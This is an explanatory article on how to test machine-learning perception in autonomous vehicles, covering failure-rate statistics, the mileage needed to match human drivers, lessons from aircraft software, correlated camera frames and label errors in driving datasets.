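# Near-zero error in autonomous driving: statistical testing, worst-case guarantees and the growth of test sets

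## How machine learning is tested and what driving demands of it

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle without a human driver. Most such systems depend on machine learning, above all for perception, which turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of the cars, people, lanes and signals nearby. In machine learning, engineers supply many examples and a program adjusts the software until its outputs match them, so the engineers do not write the rules for recognising a pedestrian themselves. They then test the software by counting its mistakes on further examples.

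Counting mistakes on a test set works very well for sorting photographs or ranking search results. Driving is harder to test because the failures that matter are rare. Traffic in the United States produces roughly one police-reported crash per half a million miles and one death per 84 million. Some researchers want to extend the counting until it can measure rates this low, while others want proofs that certain failures cannot happen.

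### Training, testing and the average

To build a pedestrian detector, engineers collect images from car cameras, and people mark the pedestrians in each one. The engineers put most of the images in a training set and the rest in a test set. A program runs the model (a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers) on the training set and computes a loss, which is zero when the output matches the human marks and grows as the output gets worse. The program repeatedly shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The engineers then stop adjusting the model and run it on the test set. They keep the test images out of training because a large enough model can memorise its training examples, in which case a perfect score on them would be no evidence of how it performs on new ones.

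A model's test error is the share of test images it gets wrong, so "99.9% accuracy" means a test error of 0.1%. In the conference keynote *Two Big Challenges in Machine Learning*, the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou (2015) described this procedure as the "single experimental paradigm" behind most of the field's progress. He thought that unusual for an empirical science, since physicists and biologists have to work much harder to design their experiments and interpret the results.

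What the test error estimates is an average over one distribution of cases. A distribution, written $D$, assigns each kind of case its frequency: a lot of dry daylight, some rain, very little snow. Let $\ell(f,x)$ be 1 if the system $f$ fails on case $x$ and 0 if it does not. The failure rate per case is then the expected loss,

$$R_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(f,x)],$$

and the test error approximates it, provided that the test cases really came from $D$. Every kind of case counts in proportion to how often it turns up. A condition that makes up one case in a million contributes at most one millionth to the average, even if the system fails in it every time.

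### Two different questions

Statistical evaluation estimates a failure rate from a sample of cases drawn as they occur in use. In symbols, the question is whether

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(f,x)] < \varepsilon$$

for some small number $\varepsilon$. Worst-case evaluation drops the frequencies and starts from a stated set of cases $S$, for instance every situation in which the car ahead brakes no harder than a given limit. The question is now whether

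$$\ell(f,x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

One failing case settles this in the negative, however rare that case may be. A proof that there is none is a guarantee.

Neither a worst-case guarantee nor an average failure rate can be derived from the other without extra information. Suppose engineers have a guarantee over $S$, and a fraction $\delta$ of the cases met in use falls outside $S$. Failures can occur only in that fraction, so the failure rate is at most $\delta$, but engineers must still estimate $\delta$ statistically. Conversely, suppose the average failure rate is $\varepsilon$ and some condition occurs with frequency $p$. The failure rate within that condition can be as high as $\varepsilon/p$. When $p$ is as small as $\varepsilon$, this limit reaches 1, and the average no longer rules out failure every time the condition occurs.

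In a hypothetical test, two detectors process the same million images, each containing one pedestrian. A thousand of the images show heavy rain at night.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in heavy rain at night (1,000 images) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Misses in all other conditions (999,000 images) | 999 | 0 |
| Average error | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Error in the worst condition | 0.1% | 100% |

Both detectors score 99.9%, but System B detects nobody in heavy rain at night. If the engineers move both to a city where those conditions make up 5% of the images, and nothing else changes, System A's error stays at 0.1% while System B's rises to 5%.

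The strict worst-case question does not separate the two detectors either, because both sometimes fail. The error within each condition does separate them, but it is still a statistical quantity, and measuring it requires someone to have thought of rain at night as a condition and collected enough images of it. System B is also not obviously the worse one to use. Engineers who know about its flaw can keep the car parked on rainy nights, but no such precaution would avoid System A's misses, which are spread across all conditions.

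### The human benchmark

The usual yardstick for how small $\varepsilon$ should be is the record of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, used US rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The latest full-year count, in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, is 39,254 deaths, about 2.42 million injured people and 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion miles.

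| United States, per 100 million miles | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Reported injuries (people) | 77 | 74 |
| Police-reported crashes | 190 | 188 |

The 188 comes from dividing NHTSA's totals; the agency does not print a crash rate there. Newer figures are available for deaths, but they are provisional. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, and its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The rate for all of 2026 will probably be higher, because the rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, below the projection for that full year.

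Deaths are the most reliable of these counts. Many smaller crashes are never reported to the police, so Kalra and Paddock also plotted adjusted estimates of 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. The National Safety Council (NSC), a US non-profit organisation, estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones. That is about 398 per 100 million miles, more than double the police-reported rate. Rates also depend on whether crashes or vehicles are counted, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. The police-reported crashes in 2024 involved about 10.9 million vehicles, or roughly 332 per 100 million miles. This is the rate to compare with a count of every crash that a driverless car is involved in, rather than the lower rate of police-reported crashes.

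The human benchmark is an average, so, like a test score, it hides large differences. In NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, occupant deaths per 100 million miles are 0.28 in large trucks, 0.63 in light trucks (which include SUVs and pickups), 1.05 in passenger cars and 28.00 on motorcycles. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver account for 0.36 of the overall rate of 1.19. A driving system that matched the national average would therefore be more dangerous than a sober driver in an ordinary car.

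### Why 99.9% is no use as a target

On most machine learning benchmarks, one error in a thousand is an excellent result. Kalra and Paddock expressed the death rate in human driving as a reliability of 99.9999989% per mile. A car with 99.9% reliability per mile would fail once every thousand miles, or 100,000 times per 100 million miles. If each failure were a crash, that would be about 530 times the police-reported crash rate.

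Test scores usually refer to images, though, and a figure such as 99.9% loses its meaning when applied to miles. Suppose a camera delivers ten images a second and the car averages 25 miles per hour. Each mile then yields 1,440 images, and a detector with 99.9% accuracy gets between one and two of them wrong. That amounts to some 144 million errors per 100 million miles, against 188 crashes for human drivers. Nearly all of those errors might be harmless. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image and finds her in the next, the car loses only a tenth of a second. If it misses her in every image because it is dark and raining, the car may hit her. A detector with 99.9% accuracy could fail in either way. A useful target therefore has to specify the failure that matters and the unit of exposure. The target error rate will then be far lower, and confirming it will take far more tests.

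### The operational design domain

Testing requires some agreement about which cases count. Engineers establish this by defining the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. The term comes from a standard by SAE International, an engineering association. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats the definition and notes that the limits may concern weather, geography, time of day or road features. Standardland's *ODD* describes one system that drives only in low-speed traffic on well-maintained, access-controlled freeways in fair weather, and another that stays inside a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. According to the international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*,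 the domain has no limits only at level 5, the top of the industry's scale of automation.

Guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to operate safely inside its domain, detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state or hand control to a person. If developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough, they may have to narrow the domain further, an option open to System B's owners. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft United Nations regulation requires manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other traffic the system will meet. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for such systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

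Both kinds of evaluation depend on the domain. In statistical evaluation, the test cases should come from driving within the domain, and the human benchmark should come from similar driving. Kalra and Paddock used national totals because they had in mind vehicles that can go anywhere a human can, and they noted that more limited systems need other benchmarks. Worst-case evaluation needs a set $S$, but the domain is only described in words such as "fair weather", and nobody has a list of all the images those words cover.

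### Weak contracts

Bottou's 2015 argument centres on this gap between a description and a specification. Software engineers build large programs out of modules, each with a contract that states what the module does with which inputs. Other programmers can rely on the contract without reading the code. A sorting routine has a strong contract because it puts any list in order, so it will work as intended even when a programmer finds an inventive use for it.

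Bottou compared it with an imaginary commercial product that detects a thousand categories of object with less than 1% errors. He called this assurance a "weak contract" because the 1% refers to one particular test set and the assurance lapses when the distribution of images changes. A programmer who uses the recogniser in an inventive way may feed it data unlike the test data and get nonsense back without warning. Bottou added that collecting new data and retraining may or may not fix this.

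Bottou doubts that better engineering could produce a strong contract for a pedestrian detector, and his reasons go deeper than the quality of present models. A programmer can write an algorithm that decides whether a drawn shape is all in one piece, and prove it correct, because that property has an exact mathematical definition. No such definition exists for whether a shape represents a mouse. Engineers turn to learning when they lack a specification, and use a large body of data instead. If they could state compactly what the data has in common, they would have a specification and would not need learning. The data is also an unreliable substitute, because when collection is automatic, nobody checks that the mix of cases matches the conditions of use. Bottou concluded that all large datasets are biased.

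Bottou conceded that ordinary software also breaks its contracts in practice, though less often, so the contrast with machine learning is not absolute. Statistical contracts can also be useful, and manufacturers of physical parts routinely rely on measured performance. Kalra and Paddock give the example of curtain air bags, which engineers can test in a laboratory because the temperatures and impacts that matter are few and easy to recreate. Nobody can list all the conditions that a driving system will meet on public roads. The weakness Bottou identified therefore comes more from the open-ended conditions attached to the percentage than from the percentage itself, and a tightly defined operational design domain does reduce it. He suggested rewarding coverage, the range of inputs that a model handles correctly, instead of average accuracy, for example with models that decline to answer when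 they are unsure.

Several fields provide evidence on how far developers can strengthen this contract, or manage with a weak one. Sampling theory, studies of test datasets and learning curves (plots of error against the amount of training data) address average error, and mathematical proofs address the worst case. Developers use simulation both to search for failures and to estimate how often they occur. Fleet records show what happened on real roads. A safety case, a structured argument for approving a vehicle, has to combine all of this evidence.

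## How many tests a very low failure rate requires

The easiest case to calculate is a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a driving system fails with probability $p$ on each test, and engineers run $n$ independent tests drawn from the conditions of use. The system gets through all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Since a bad system can also get through by luck, the engineers make $n$ large enough to keep the chance of that at or below 5%:

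$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$. Statisticians call this the rule of three and mostly use it in the other direction. After $n$ tests without a failure, one can claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. By this rule, a surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can claim only that the risk of death is below 1%.

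| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% per test | 299 |
| 0.1% per test | 2,995 |
| One in a million per test | about 3 million |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | 275 million miles |

The last row treats every mile as one test. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance would be 252 million miles. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, and because the upper bound $3/n$ never reaches zero, no amount of sampling can guarantee that failures will never occur.

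The 95% describes the testing procedure. If many developers brought systems whose true failure rate was exactly $p$, about one in twenty would pass. Changing the confidence level changes the required distance less than one might expect. According to Kalra and Paddock, car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. For the human death rate, that would require 64 million failure-free miles, compared with 423 million at 99% confidence.

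### When failures turn up

A test programme of this length will probably see some failures, even if the system is good. If engineers have seen $k$ failures, they need enough tests that a system with failure rate $p$ would produce $k$ or fewer only 5% of the time. For small $p$ the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, with mean $np$. The condition becomes

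$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} e^{-np}\,\frac{(np)^i}{i!} \le 0.05.$$

| Failures seen | Tests at 95% confidence | Miles, for 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/p | 711 million |
| 10 | 17.0/p | 1.56 billion |

A single death therefore adds 160 million miles to the test. Starting with the zero-failure plan and moving down the table after each failure weakens the claim. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at $3.0/p$ and, if it has had one failure by then, another chance of passing at $4.7/p$. Its total chance of passing is about 7.6%, and every further extension adds to that. Engineers who want the option of extending the test have to set a stricter threshold from the start.

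Even a system safer than human drivers can easily fail the zero-failure test. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about one time in four. So 275 million miles is a minimum, and a developer who planned for exactly that distance would risk failing the test with a safe car.

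### The RAND calculations

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover this minimum of 275 million miles. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculated that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. But a regulator would have to let those 10,000 cars onto the roads before anyone had the evidence, and Kalra accepted this when she wrote that "widespread deployment will be the true test".

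Failure-free miles only put a ceiling on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, someone has to count deaths. If a fleet has $x$ deaths in $n$ miles, the estimate is $x/n$. Chance alone makes a count of this kind vary by about $\sqrt{x}$, so a 95% confidence interval extends roughly $1.96\sqrt{x}$ to either side, or $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ as a fraction of the estimate. For a precision of 20%,

$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96.$$

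At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet of 100 would need 400 years to drive. (Americans drive about 9 billion miles a day, which is why the human rate is known so precisely.) Halving the margin of error to 10% would quadruple the requirement to 384 deaths and about 35 billion miles.

Under this formula, the precision of the estimate depends only on the number of failures, so a better system is harder to measure. If developers halve the failure rate, the cars must drive twice as far to produce the same 96 deaths and the same precision. A car ten times safer than human drivers would need to drive 88 billion miles.

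Regulators may not need to know the rate this precisely if they only want to know whether the cars beat human drivers. Let $H$ be the human death rate and $\lambda$ the true rate of the driving system. Kalra and Paddock gave the mileage as

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2.$$

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, which limits the risk of declaring a system better than human drivers when it is not. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that a system that is better by the assumed margin has an 80% chance of passing. For a system 20% better than human drivers, the required distance is about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving for the 100 cars. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the driving system about 99. Each count could differ by ten or so by chance, which helps explain why the test must be so long. Kalra and Paddock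 also calculated a shorter test of 5 billion miles, but its power is only 50%, so a developer whose car is 20% safer would have a 50% chance of failing to show it. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, which they called "almost ludicrous".

Unlike the estimate of the rate, this comparison gets easier as the system improves, because the gap $H-\lambda$ widens. The formula overstates this effect because it replaces the Poisson distribution with a normal curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommended only where one expects more than 30 failures. For test sets, 37steps' *error in error* sets the minimum at ten. For a system 80% better than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, which must be too low because even a perfect record takes 275 million. The Poisson calculation gives about 578 million. For a 50% improvement, it gives 1.8 billion miles, while the formula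 gives 1.1 billion. The correction strengthens Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that a fleet of 100 cars could not practically show any improvement between 5% and 90%.

A non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mentioned, would require fewer miles because it only has to show that the system is no more than a small margin worse than human drivers. If regulators allowed a margin of 20% and the system were actually 20% better, the gap to detect would double and the required mileage would fall to a quarter, about 2.8 billion miles. Whether a regulator should accept a car that might be 20% worse is a political question.

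Uncertainty in $H$, which is left out of all these figures, has the opposite effect. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that a single year's total is only an estimate and that the human rate changes, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The sampling error hardly matters, because with more than 30,000 deaths a year it is well under 1% of the national total. The changes in the rate do matter. The rise from 1.09 in 2013 to 1.19 in 2024 is about half as large as the 20% improvement that the test is supposed to detect.

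### Guyon's rule for test sets

In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (1998), the machine-learning researchers Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues reached nearly the same number for handwriting recognition. If a program misreads about 1% of characters, testing it on at least 10,000 independent characters guarantees with 95% confidence that its true error rate is no more than 1.25 times the measured one. When two programs are tested on the same characters, a difference of 30% of the measured error rate is also unlikely to be due to chance.

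*Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, a planning document for a machine-learning competition, gives the rule of thumb $n = 100/p$, where $n$ is the number of test examples and $p$ is the error rate. At a 1% error rate, for example, the rule requires 10,000 characters, which give 100 expected mistakes. The 100 is practically the same as Kalra and Paddock's 96 because in both cases the precision depends on the number of failures counted. Applied to the rate of deaths per mile in human driving, the rule gives 9.2 billion miles.

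The rule has caused few problems for most of machine learning because $p$ was large. At a 1% error rate, a test set of 10,000 images is enough. At 0.1% it has to grow to 100,000, and at one in a million to 100 million, and people have to label every image. If a benchmark stays the same size while models improve, it gradually becomes unable to rank them. A model with an error rate of 0.01% is expected to make one mistake on 10,000 images, so one model may beat another only because of which images were included.

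### The older problem in aircraft software

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. The target for civil airliners was fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation, although software faults were formally exempt. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought the exemption unreasonable but the target fairly sensible. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets the target still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

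Littlewood and Strigini then asked how much failure-free operation would support a claim at this level. If an observer has watched a system run for some period without a failure, and has no other evidence, they can give even odds that it will run for another period of the same length without one. Even odds on $10^9$ failure-free hours therefore require $10^9$ hours of failure-free observation, or about 114,000 years for a single unit. The rule of three, with its 95% confidence, would require three times as long. Prior evidence about the design can reduce the observation time, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this evidence has to be nearly as strong as the conclusion.

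In the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a whole ten-hour flight. They calculated that seeing one failure would take an average of $10^{10}$ hours of testing, which is 1.14 million years with one unit, 114,155 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000. They thought the cost of the equipment would rarely allow more than ten units.

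Testers normally fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli also checked whether the trend of improvement could replace the missing test hours. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. They extended the trend to the aircraft target and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years of running the program. Littlewood and Strigini saw the beginning of the same slowdown in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults appear early, so the later a fault appears, the less its removal improves the program.

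Driving is a less extreme case. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, roughly 270 times the airliner target. Butler and Finelli used the word "ultrareliability" for rates below $10^{-7}$, so human drivers fall just short of it. Car makers can also build thousands of test vehicles, so demonstrating on the road that a system matches the average human driver is expensive but possible. A target a hundred times lower than the human rate would be within a factor of three of the airliner target, and the industry would face the same testing problem as the aircraft engineers.

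Some of the 1993 pessimism is out of date. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, held to their main point but noted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are then about the test equipment, such as whether the simulated inputs are realistic and whether the program that marks each output as right or wrong can be trusted. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, often a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per use. How low a failure probability one can demonstrate depends on the particular system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

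### From the average to a single condition

All the figures so far concern an average over all driving, and System B, the detector that was blind to pedestrians in heavy rain at night, could do well on such a test. Bounding the failure rate within one condition takes $3/p$ failure-free tests in that condition. If the condition makes up a share $q$ of driving and the tests come at random, the engineers have to run about

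$$\frac{3}{pq}$$

tests in total. Rain at night supplied one image in a thousand in that example. To show a miss rate below 0.1% there, engineers need 3,000 such images and must collect about 3 million at random to get them. On the road, showing that the death rate in a condition covering 1% of miles is no higher than the human average would take 27.5 billion miles without a death in that condition.

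One long test drive can cover many conditions at once, and the rarest condition determines its length. The drive must be longer still if engineers want to be confident in all the results together. If they test 100 conditions at 95% confidence each, and the system is at the limit in all of them, they should expect to clear about five in error. To be 95% sure of clearing none in error, they can divide the 5% among the 100 conditions, which raises the required distance from $3/(pq)$ to about $7.6/(pq)$. For 100 equally common conditions and the human death rate, that is 70 billion miles.

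It is debatable whether anyone needs the same low rate in every condition. The bound on the average caps the rate within the condition at $p/q$, which is enough for someone who cares only about the total number of deaths. A pedestrian who walks home in the rain every night has reason to want a lower cap. But the fair benchmark for that pedestrian is the human death rate on rainy nights, and if this is, say, three times the average, the test needs to be only a third as large as one based on the average rate.

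Engineers can avoid the factor $1/q$ by sending the cars out whenever it rains at night. They must still drive 275 million miles on rainy nights, and the method works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. Engineers can find a situation that nobody has listed only by chance. By the same arithmetic, they would have to drive 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one that occurs once in 10 million miles. This is the strongest reason to look for methods other than random driving, whether one prefers proofs or statistics.

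### Independent tests of a fixed system

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, in a business-statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Some miles can still be more dangerous than others. If testers draw each case at random from the same mix of conditions, the probability that the next draw ends in failure is the average over the mix, and the rule applies. It no longer applies when the mix changes. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of operating systems, whose reliability differed greatly between computer sites running the same software. Likewise, testing a fleet in Phoenix provides little evidence about how it would perform in Boston in January.

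Independence is harder to ensure. Guyon and colleagues suggested taking 100 characters from each of 100 writers, because 10,000 characters in one person's hand would mostly measure how readable that person's writing is. A car camera that takes ten images a second produces 3,000 images in five minutes, perhaps of a single street with the same few pedestrians. If the system made no errors on them, the rule of three would give an error rate below 0.1%, but that claim would be worthless. Failures on the road can also cluster. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so one wrong entry in a shared map could cause several of them to crash in the same way on the same afternoon. Deaths are not fully independent either, since one crash can kill several people. When failures cluster, 96 deaths provide less information than the formula assumes, so the required mileage goes up.

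The system must also stay the same throughout the test. The hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, and no developer would leave the software unchanged for that long. Strictly, the mileage count should restart with every release, because a change meant to fix one fault may introduce another. In practice, developers argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies to the new version. They may well be right, but that is a judgement about the software that the mileage alone cannot support.

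### Counting crashes instead of deaths

The obvious way to shorten the test is to count something more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for injuries and crashes:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
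| Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A few days after the press covered the RAND report, the safety engineer Peter Bishop argued on a mailing list that crashes might be the measure that matters. Seat belts and air bags keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) read the required distance off the RAND graph as about 1 million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. The RAND table gives 1.6 million, but the difference hardly affects his point.

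More importantly, those miles must be free of crashes. Human drivers would have about three reported crashes in 1.6 million miles, and a car with half their crash rate would have only a 22% chance of having none. Google's test cars were in 11 crashes in their first 1.3 million miles, though seven were too minor for an official report. For a modest improvement, the 65 million miles in the bottom row are a more realistic figure. A commercial fleet could still drive that far, and the figure for deaths is about 170 times higher.

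Crashes are harder to count than deaths, however, because so many go unreported. A driving system with 250 crashes per 100 million miles would be 32% worse than human drivers by the reported rate of 190, but 35% better by the adjusted estimate of 382. Testing the system over more miles cannot resolve this, because the uncertainty is in the human crash rate.

Bishop's argument also holds only if driverless cars' crashes are about as severe as those of human drivers, who cause roughly one death per 174 reported crashes. They could easily be more or less severe. A cautious car might have many harmless rear-end collisions at junctions. A car with half as many crashes as human drivers, each three times as likely to kill, would have a death rate 50% above theirs. The crash count would not reveal this, and the death count would not reveal it for a long time, because even human drivers would cause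 fewer than one death in 65 million miles. Counting injuries is a reasonable compromise, since injuries are closer than crashes to the harm people care about and the 161 million miles required is still a feasible distance.

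## Why a larger perception test set may not measure a smaller error

Counting frames instead of miles gives a much larger number. A frame is one camera image or one sweep of another sensor. At 1,440 frames per mile, as in the earlier example of a camera taking ten images a second, a fleet can gather a billion frames in under 700,000 miles. If the detector made no mistakes on them, the rule of three would put its error rate below three in a billion, but only if every frame were a separate test with a known right answer. The image and lidar collections that developers use meet neither condition.

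### From miles to frames

The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles converts to

$$\frac{1.09\times10^{-8}}{1440} \approx 7.6\times10^{-12}$$

deaths per frame. If every frame error were independent of the others and killed someone, a perception system would need this error rate to match human drivers, and demonstrating it would take about 400 billion frames without an error. That is only the familiar 275 million miles in another unit. The target also depends on the camera. At 20 frames a second the permitted error per frame halves, although the car is no safer or more dangerous than before.

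Most frame errors are harmless, and they tend to come in runs. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) analysed a simplified case in which a car drives along a straight road and has to stop for stationary objects. The car brakes as soon as one distance estimate falls below a threshold, so it hits an object only if the perception system gets every frame in the approach zone wrong. If there are ten such frames and the system gets each of them wrong 10% of the time, the car hits one object in 10 billion when the errors are independent, but one in ten when they always occur together. Frame accuracy is 90% in both cases, so it predicts crashes poorly.

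Vaicenavicius and colleagues did not try to guess how strongly the frames depend on each other. To hit the object, the system must fail even in the frame where failure is least likely, so whatever the dependence,

$$P(\text{collision}) \le \min_j P(\text{miss in frame } j).$$

In their example, the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If objects appear less than once per 100 km and the system misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them in its best frame, the car meets the target. The chances of error in the two estimates add up, so 97.5% confidence in each gives 95% confidence overall.

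Demonstrating the miss rate at that confidence level requires about 3,700 approaches without a miss. Engineers who waited for the objects to turn up on the road would have to drive some 370,000 km, further than the 300,000 collision-free kilometres that a direct test requires. They save effort only if they place objects on a test track or reuse old recordings, and then they have to show that those objects resemble the ones a car would meet on the road. The method does have an advantage, because the perception results remain valid if only the brakes change.

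The example treats unnecessary braking as harmless, which is reasonable on an empty road but not in traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) therefore sets limits both for dangerous misses and for "ghosts", safe situations that the sensing system classifies as dangerous. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes counting a sensing error as a failure only if it could affect safety. This is the right principle, but someone must decide which errors could affect safety. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) chose to keep frames that show no relevant road user, because some fatal crashes of cars with driver assistance began in situations that people would not have considered critical.

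### Neighbouring frames

Test sets usually consist of short clips. How much the frames within a clip repeat each other depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the errors in any two of them. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. For $n$ frames in clips of $m$ frames each, the equivalent number of independent frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

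With 200 frames per clip and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 100.5, so a million frames are equivalent to about 10,000 independent ones. If the detector makes no errors on the million frames, the upper bound on its error rate is roughly 0.03%, compared with 0.0003% if the frames were independent.

Most of the frames in such a test set add almost no information. The million frames come from 5,000 clips, and if the engineers kept only ten frames from each, the remaining 50,000 would still be equivalent to about 9,100 independent ones. A higher frame rate would not help either, so the engineers need more clips, preferably from different streets and days.

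The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Gottschalk and colleagues made what they called an ad hoc assumption that little correlation remains after the car has driven 10 metres. A 200-frame clip at 25 miles per hour covers about 220 metres, so it would contain 22 useful frames, compared with two under the formula. Probably no single distance is right for every kind of failure. Glare may last until the next bend, while heavy rain can last all evening. If rain makes the detector fail, a whole evening's recording may count as little more than one test.

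Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by counting each encounter, such as one approach to one pedestrian, as a single test. Correlation between frames within an encounter then no longer matters, but there are far fewer tests, and encounters on the same rainy evening are still correlated.

### Wrong labels

To count errors, testers need the right answer, or label, for every frame, but the people and programs that supply labels also make mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten test sets of images, text and sound. The rates ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches in QuickDraw. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five people examined each one that the researchers selected for checking.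 About half of the labels they examined were wrong. The 3.3% is a lower limit because nobody checked the labels that the program hadn't flagged.

The most common labelling mistake in driving data is leaving out an object. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a dataset published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. In another dataset, an internal audit had missed an unlabelled motorcycle close to the car.

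Researchers still use KITTI, a collection of street scenes from 2012, and have audited it several times. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. *AutoVDC* (2025), a study of automatic label cleaning, lists 39 wrong annotations that remained in its KITTI test images after filtering, including a van labelled as a car.

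The most thorough audit is *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). It relabelled KITTI and Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, with at least 11 people judging what each object was. Experts then searched 600 KITTI images and 500 Cityscapes images for objects that both the old and new labels had missed.

| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects missing from the original labels | 41.5% | 11.1% |
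| Visible objects missing from the new labels | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Clear, larger objects newly found, per 100 original labels | 2.4 | 3.6 |

KITTI's labellers were less careless than the 41.5% suggests. It includes objects in regions that they had deliberately marked "don't care", and many of the missing objects are small or partly hidden. The bottom row counts only objects at least 40 pixels high that the annotators recognised with high agreement. A few per cent of even these objects are missing from the original labels, and the new labels are also incomplete.

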